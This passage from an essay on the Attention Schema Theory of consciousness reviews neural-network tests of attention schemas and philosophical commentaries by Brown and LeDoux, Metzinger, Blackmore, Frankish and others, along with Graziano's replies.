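Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted this design to separate the possible benefits. They trained networks to sort pictures of objects such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They then recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of them. A second network, the receiver, had to learn to tell real patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The receiver's accuracy was 80.9% when both networks had a schema, 70.6% when only the sender did, 54.6% when only the receiver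 did, and 52.8% when neither did.

So a schema helped a network judge another's attention, but it did much more to make the network's own attention easy to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network also becomes simpler and more regular as it learns to predict itself. The schema did not significantly affect how well networks sorted pictures or learned a second sorting task. This suggests that the benefit was specific to attention and did not come just from a more complex network.

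The sender's advantage has another possible explanation. The schema networks switched off some of their attention scores, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this step. The patterns had more gaps, which might have made scrambling easier to spot even if predicting attention played no part. A network that switched off scores without learning to predict them would be a useful comparison.

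Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together, with a penalty for choosing the same pixels. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner coloured few. One would expect this if the schema mainly made the network that had it easier to predict.

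### A larger test in transformers

In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much wider range of tasks. Their module compresses a transformer's attention scores into a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the scores from those codes and adds the reconstruction to the original scores. They compared transformers with and without the module.

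The version with the module learned faster and classified pictures more accurately on most of the image collections Saxena and colleagues tried, but the gains varied widely. When a network had to do two different tasks with pictures of triangles, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7%. On a set of medical images of eyes, the best version improved accuracy only from 83.44% to 83.46%, and other versions did worse than the original transformer. When the researchers altered pictures slightly to fool the networks, the module helped consistently against one method of attack, but against another it made performance worse on one set of pictures at every attack strength they tried.

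These gains contrast with Farrell and colleagues' finding that a schema didn't help networks to sort pictures. The two studies used different modules and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Saxena and colleagues' module is also further from what Graziano describes, because it only compresses and rebuilds the current attention scores, whereas an attention schema should also predict what attention will do next. The standard transformers had no extra module, so some of the improvement may have come from the added processing. A fairer test would give them a module of the same size that didn't represent attention.

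## The commentaries and Graziano's replies

Several commentators accepted that the brain models its own attention but doubted that such a model would explain experience, or that attention belonged at the centre of the theory. The first doubt is about what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so more data on attention and awareness would do little to settle it.

### Is there an experience left to explain?

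Brown and LeDoux (2020), in *Higher-Order Memory Schema and Consciousness Experience*, argue that Graziano makes a fundamental error by taking "subjective experience" to mean something non-physical and then explaining why people wrongly believe they have it. For Brown and LeDoux, the term means what it is like to see an apple or feel a pain, and the idea that this experience is non-physical is an extra theoretical claim. Graziano also writes that "someone is home", though slightly misled about his or her nature. Brown and LeDoux reply that if someone is home, then there is subjective experience, and AST could be a theory of it.

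Lane (2020), in *Somebody is home*, complains that AST is "exclusively cognitive" because it leaves people with a stubborn false belief and no experience. He thinks experience could just as easily be real and be nothing like a soul or an aura. He suggests looking at the brain's spontaneous activity, which affects whether people judge a sight or sound to be related to themselves. Similar activity occurs in some patients with disorders of consciousness when they hear their own names. Its strength helps doctors distinguish unresponsive patients from minimally conscious ones and predict recovery. This is good evidence that a brain response accompanies consciousness, but it doesn't show that the response is an experience rather than just more information processing.

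Graziano attributes the same worry to Rosenthal (2020, *Competing models of consciousness*), Gennaro (2020, *Some questions about the attention schema theory*), and Masciari and Carruthers (2020, *What explains the "hard" problem of consciousness?*). Rosenthal, who originated higher-order thought theory, also argues that i-consciousness, the physical half of the target article's distinction, isn't consciousness, since all the information processing involved could happen without anything being conscious. If he is right, AST links a kind of consciousness that doesn't exist to a process that isn't consciousness, and leaves out ordinary consciousness.

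Graziano replies that even people with a real inner consciousness could claim to have it only because their brains contained information describing it. The explanation "I say I have it because I have it" therefore leaves out the role of that information.

In his 2024 article, Graziano develops this into a problem about two arrows. Arrow A runs from neurons to a conscious feeling, and most theories of consciousness try to explain it. Arrow B runs from the feeling back to the neurons, and he thinks researchers rarely consider it. For a feeling to be the reason someone reports it, it must change the activity of particular neurons in a pattern that represents the feeling. Graziano says this would require neurons that detect feelings the way the retina detects light, and he compares them to Geiger counters for consciousness. Without Arrow B, the brain could produce a magnificent experience that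 had no effect on what the person believed or said about it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experience is more than brain activity. But Brown and LeDoux say that the representations behind experience are "nothing but brain activity". If they are right, an experience can affect other neurons in the usual way and the brain needs no special detector. Graziano says the detectors would have to respond to the feeling itself and not to the physical mechanism that causes it. That assumes the feeling and the mechanism are different things, which Brown and LeDoux deny.

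In *Consciousness explained or described?*, Schurger and Graziano (2022) come closer to an answer. They consider the claim that consciousness is identical to some physical property, as water is identical to H2O. They argue that scientists can examine water from the outside but have no such data about consciousness, and that introspection gives people access to the contents of consciousness, not consciousness itself. This makes an identity hard to confirm, but it could still be true. AST has a similar difficulty, since Graziano also relies on people's reports when he argues that awareness resembles attention.

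The information step also doesn't show that nothing further needs explaining. People's claims about their arms depend on the arm schema, but nobody concludes from this that arms don't exist. Graziano wrote in 2024 that people's certainty about their experience "is not evidence that we have it" but is strong evidence of a model. But a person's report of having an arm is good evidence of an arm, because real arms usually shape the arm schema. Whether reports of experience are good evidence of experience likewise depends on what shapes the model behind them, which the information step doesn't establish.

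Graziano has a better argument, based on economy. In *Consciousness is already solved* (2022), he says that theories that include an actual, intangible feeling add "a magical red herring" and leave people's beliefs and claims unexplained. If a model of attention fully explains those beliefs and claims, a real feeling isn't needed to explain them. The "hard problem" is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain processes come with experience at all. Lane predicts that its defenders will say AST ignores the very thing that needs explaining, since they regard experience as a datum and not as a hypothesis about why people talk as they do.

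Schurger and Graziano concede part of this. They agree that AST doesn't explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience, but only why people are convinced they have them. They defend the change of subject with a story about ancient scholars who want to know how the sun's fire goes out each evening and relights each morning. A scholar called Jake says that the fire never goes out and that the sun disappears because the earth turns and blocks the view. His rivals could accuse him of dodging the question, but he is right. The story shows that replacing a question can be progress. However, Jake's rivals could eventually check his answer, for instance by asking travellers from further west whether the sun was still up, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check that experience, as people conceive it, is absent.

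In an earlier reply to Chalmers, *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (2019), Graziano admitted that AST "does not easily pin down" what awareness itself is. He said this was because AST is an engineering theory, not a philosophical one. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Brown and LeDoux's objection. The information step rebuts the argument that people must have a non-physical essence because they are sure they do, but not the view that experience is physical, real and still in need of an explanation.

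### Should AST call itself illusionism?

Other commentators thought Graziano didn't go far enough. In *But AST really is illusionism* (2020), Blackmore points out that an illusion is usually something that differs from how it appears, not something that doesn't exist, so the target article's account of m-consciousness is clearly illusionist. She adds that Graziano's 2019 book had already accepted the label while warning that it could kill a theory. She also objects to calling i-consciousness a kind of consciousness, because readers may imagine that an apple becomes conscious when it reaches the global workspace, before the attention schema has done anything, which would bring back the mystery AST was meant to remove.

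Dennett thought the target article "basically right". The philosopher Keith Frankish, a leading illusionist, also approved of its aim. According to the blog post *The response schema*, Frankish thinks many theories either explain only information processing or try to explain phenomenal consciousness as if it were real. He prefers to ask why people think they have phenomenal consciousness, as AST does.

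Graziano replies that the word "illusion" distracts from the base reality in his theory, which is attention. He would rather call m-consciousness a caricature, because a caricature simplifies and distorts something real and is usually useful. He says he doesn't mind if people call AST illusionist.

By 2024 Graziano was calling AST illusionist himself. *Illusionism Big and Small* describes it as "overtly illusionist" and, to his knowledge, the only such theory in cognitive neuroscience. He still thinks "caricature" may be the better word, and he separates his view from "hard illusionism", on which the brain's model of consciousness represents nothing. He finds that unlikely, because people everywhere would probably not have evolved a resource-intensive model of something that isn't there. The theory hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, so Blackmore was right to call it illusionist.

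But there is also a substantive disagreement. Brown and LeDoux classify AST as "weak illusionism", in which consciousness exists but isn't quite what it seems. That fits the remark about someone being home, but not the target article's imaginary machine, which has the architecture proposed for the brain and experiences nothing. Calling people's idea of awareness a "caricature" of attention doesn't resolve the tension, because a caricature can exaggerate real features or add false ones. Attention does select things and affect behaviour, so those parts of the idea correspond to something real. It is less clear that attention has any feature corresponding to the feeling of seeing red. If it has none, that part of the idea is an illusion in the strong sense.

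Graziano's broader use of "illusionism" in 2024 makes the term less informative. He argues that any working theory of consciousness almost certainly needs some element of illusionism, because the brain's models are never fully accurate. By that definition, colour vision is illusionist too, and so is Brown and LeDoux's theory, which they say has elements of weak illusionism "without ghostly dualism". Someone can accept that people misdescribe their experiences and still think that people have them.

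People may also misdescribe themselves less than Graziano suggests. Panagiotaropoulos, Wang and Dehaene (2020), in *Hierarchical architecture of conscious processing and subjective experience*, argue that the brain's models of its own processing are mostly right, as they must be to guide decisions. People can often tell when they have made an error and how long they took to respond. In one visual search task, people's reports of how often their attention had moved correlated with their response times, even after the researchers controlled for the number of items on the screen. People do fail to notice some things, such as the time one task spends waiting for another to finish. These findings are compatible with AST, because a model can be accurate about what attention is doing and still be badly wrong about what attention is.

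### Why a model of attention?

Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, who defend a neural version of global workspace theory, see no reason to limit the self-model to attention. They argue that monitoring errors, choosing between strategies and representing one's own body all need richer models. Other commentators propose specific alternatives or additions.

Frankish suggested a "response schema" in a passage that *The response schema* quotes at length. When information reaches the global workspace, systems for memory, emotion, movement and so on all react. Frankish supposes that the brain builds a simplified model of the overall pattern of reactions, with dimensions such as approach against retreat and arousal against depression, and attaches it to the perception that set them off. People would then judge that the perception had a powerful quality they couldn't describe. In the case of pain,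 the brain would model a set of strong aversive reactions as a single negative state, which people would report as "an ineffable awfulness".

Brown and LeDoux give memory the central role. In their theory, non-conscious memory schemas are templates that the current situation fills in, and they form the basis for higher-order experiences. Such schemas would help to explain what a person experiences, which Brown and LeDoux say AST can't do. They suggest that attention might assemble the schemas and select from them.

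Graziano calls Frankish's idea "excellent" but thinks other schemas explain the contents of experience. He ties awareness itself to attention because the two vary together from moment to moment. People can be aware of a memory, an emotion or a decision, but awareness doesn't come and go with any of these.

This is a good answer to the proposal about memory. It also works fairly well against the idea that a response schema could completely replace the attention schema, since people claim to experience things that provoke hardly any reaction, such as a patch of grey wall. But Frankish's idea is still a partial rival to AST, because a response schema would lead people to report an indescribable subjective quality, which is much of what Graziano wants the attention schema to explain.

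The argument from covariation is weaker at ruling out processes closely related to attention. In 2024 Graziano considered six candidates for what the brain's model of consciousness represents: a magical essence, nothing, integrated information, the global workspace, attention, and a "deep, selective processing" of information that includes the previous three. He preferred the last. Attention strengthens signals until they reach the workspace, and binds features such as colour and shape into one object. He therefore compared theorists of attention, the workspace and integration to the blind men who each feel a different part of an elephant. If he is right, awareness should vary closely with all three, and covariation can't show that the model is specifically of attention. Graziano doesn't regard this as a loss, because he thinks a model of the workspace is a type of model of attention.

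### Experience without an attention schema

In *Self-modeling epistemic spaces and the contraction principle*, Metzinger (2020) argues that AST is immediately refuted by states that are conscious but lack any attention schema. Some experienced meditators report "non-dual" awareness, with no sense of a self set apart from an object, of time passing, of being anywhere, or of focusing their attention. Fast-acting psychedelic drugs such as DMT can cause a complete loss of the sense of self, and some people report being conscious during dreamless sleep.

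Metzinger's alternative begins with arousal, which the brain must control to manage sleeping and waking. Successful control gives a person tonic alertness, a standing capacity for sustained attention without an outside cue. He proposes that the simplest form of consciousness is the brain's predictive model of this alertness, which people experience as bare wakefulness. In his account, an attention schema plays a role only in more complex experience, where it helps create the sense of being a self directed at something.

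Graziano replies that people can direct attention to internal states, so someone who isn't attending to the outside world may still be attending to something. He adds that awareness should sometimes diverge from attention, perhaps especially in meditation, under drugs or at the edge of sleep, "when the normal mechanism slips".

The second reply doesn't answer the objection. When a schema and its object don't match, the schema still exists, as when a person with a phantom limb has an arm schema but no arm. Metzinger describes people who have experiences but no attention schema, which is more like feeling an arm without an arm schema. This is incompatible with AST, because without the schema people would have no basis for claiming to be aware.

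Graziano could have questioned whether the schema is absent. Metzinger infers its absence from how people describe the states, and the studies he cites had no independent way to detect an attention schema. In AST, separate models supply the "I" and the "X" in "I am aware of X", so if both were inactive, the attention schema could still depict awareness without a subject or an object. Metzinger himself quotes an earlier book by Graziano that describes awareness as "free floating, unattached to its subject or its object". Blackmore's suggestion that the schema may model much broader kinds of attention in exceptional states also fits the idea that it is still present.

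Another difficulty is that people usually describe these states afterwards, when their attention schema is presumably working normally again and could affect how they remember the episode. Testing their control of attention during the state would be better evidence, but the test might end the state. So these reports don't refute AST, but they do need explaining, and a model of alertness explains them more directly. In both Metzinger's proposal and Graziano's, the brain controls a process, models it and takes the model's contents for consciousness. If Metzinger is right, this kind of reasoning could be sound and AST could still be wrong that the process is attention.

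### Is the attention schema a higher-order thought?

Several commentators asked whether the attention schema is a higher-order state. In *Theories of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block defines the higher-order approach as the view that an experience is conscious "only in virtue of another state that is about the experience". Graziano gives a qualified yes. The schema is higher-order in that it represents how the brain is handling information, but lower-order in that the brain builds it automatically, as it builds a visual model of a hamburger, and thought has only partial access to it.

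Brown and LeDoux think Graziano misdescribes their higher-order theory. On their account, a higher-order thought represents a person's own mental state, such as seeing an apple. The attention schema doesn't represent the visual information again, so they argue that it doesn't amount to awareness of one's mental life. They also say that higher-order thoughts arise automatically and without effort, which undercuts Graziano's claim that the attention schema differs from traditional higher-order thoughts by being automatic. Brown, Lau and LeDoux had already complained in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (2019) that critics often misunderstood the theory.

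AST and higher-order theory differ over what the higher-order state does. Schurger and Graziano write that, in AST, a higher-order thought doesn't make anyone conscious but "tells you that you have consciousness". Graziano objects that some versions of higher-order theory specify only when a mysterious experience arises. That may be fair to those versions, but Brown and LeDoux say that awareness of one's mental life consists in representing it again, so there is no further step at which a mysterious experience could arise. Rosenthal is therefore right that the theories compete in important ways. AST borrows the structure of higher-order theory but drops its central claim, that the right kind of representation makes a mental state conscious.

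Lane thinks AST also inherits a weakness from higher-order theory, because both allow the brain to misrepresent the self, which makes it unclear who is "home". Graziano replies that other models supply the "I". This limits what AST has to explain, but it leaves Lane's question to some other theory.

### Mysticism and non-cognitive theories

Graziano's later restatements are more combative. In *Consciousness is already solved*, he compares his reasoning to 2 + 2 = 4 and admits to "some frustration" that the debate continues. In his longer 2022 paper, *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, he blames mysticism for making the problem look intractable.

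The philosopher Tony Cheng replied to Graziano's 2022 paper in *Demystifying Consciousness and Non-cognitive Theories of Consciousness*. Cheng argues that Graziano has picked the wrong opponent, but does not dispute his principles. Graziano presents the hard problem as assuming that experience is non-physical. Cheng thinks the problem arises because experience seems to resist any analysis in terms of what it does, and even someone who firmly believes that the world is purely physical can find it compelling. He sees the real division as between cognitive theories such as AST and non-cognitive theories such as Block's. Block's claim that consciousness "overflows" attention, so that people experience more than they attend to, contradicts AST without appealing to anything mystical.

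In 2024 Graziano still divides explanations of consciousness into "magic and illusionism", and suggests that discomfort with advancing technology helped make the magical explanations popular. Block, who defends a biological account of experience, doesn't fit easily into either category. A biological state can affect neurons, so the problem of Arrow B doesn't refute Block's view, just as it doesn't refute Brown and LeDoux's.

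The information step does raise a more practical problem for Block. If some experiences go beyond what people can attend to and report, researchers need evidence of them that doesn't depend on people's claims. Graziano can explain why people say they see more than they can describe, since the brain's simplified model may depict their awareness as richer than it is. To choose between the two views, researchers would need a measure of experience that both sides accepted, but Graziano holds that they can measure only what people believe and say.
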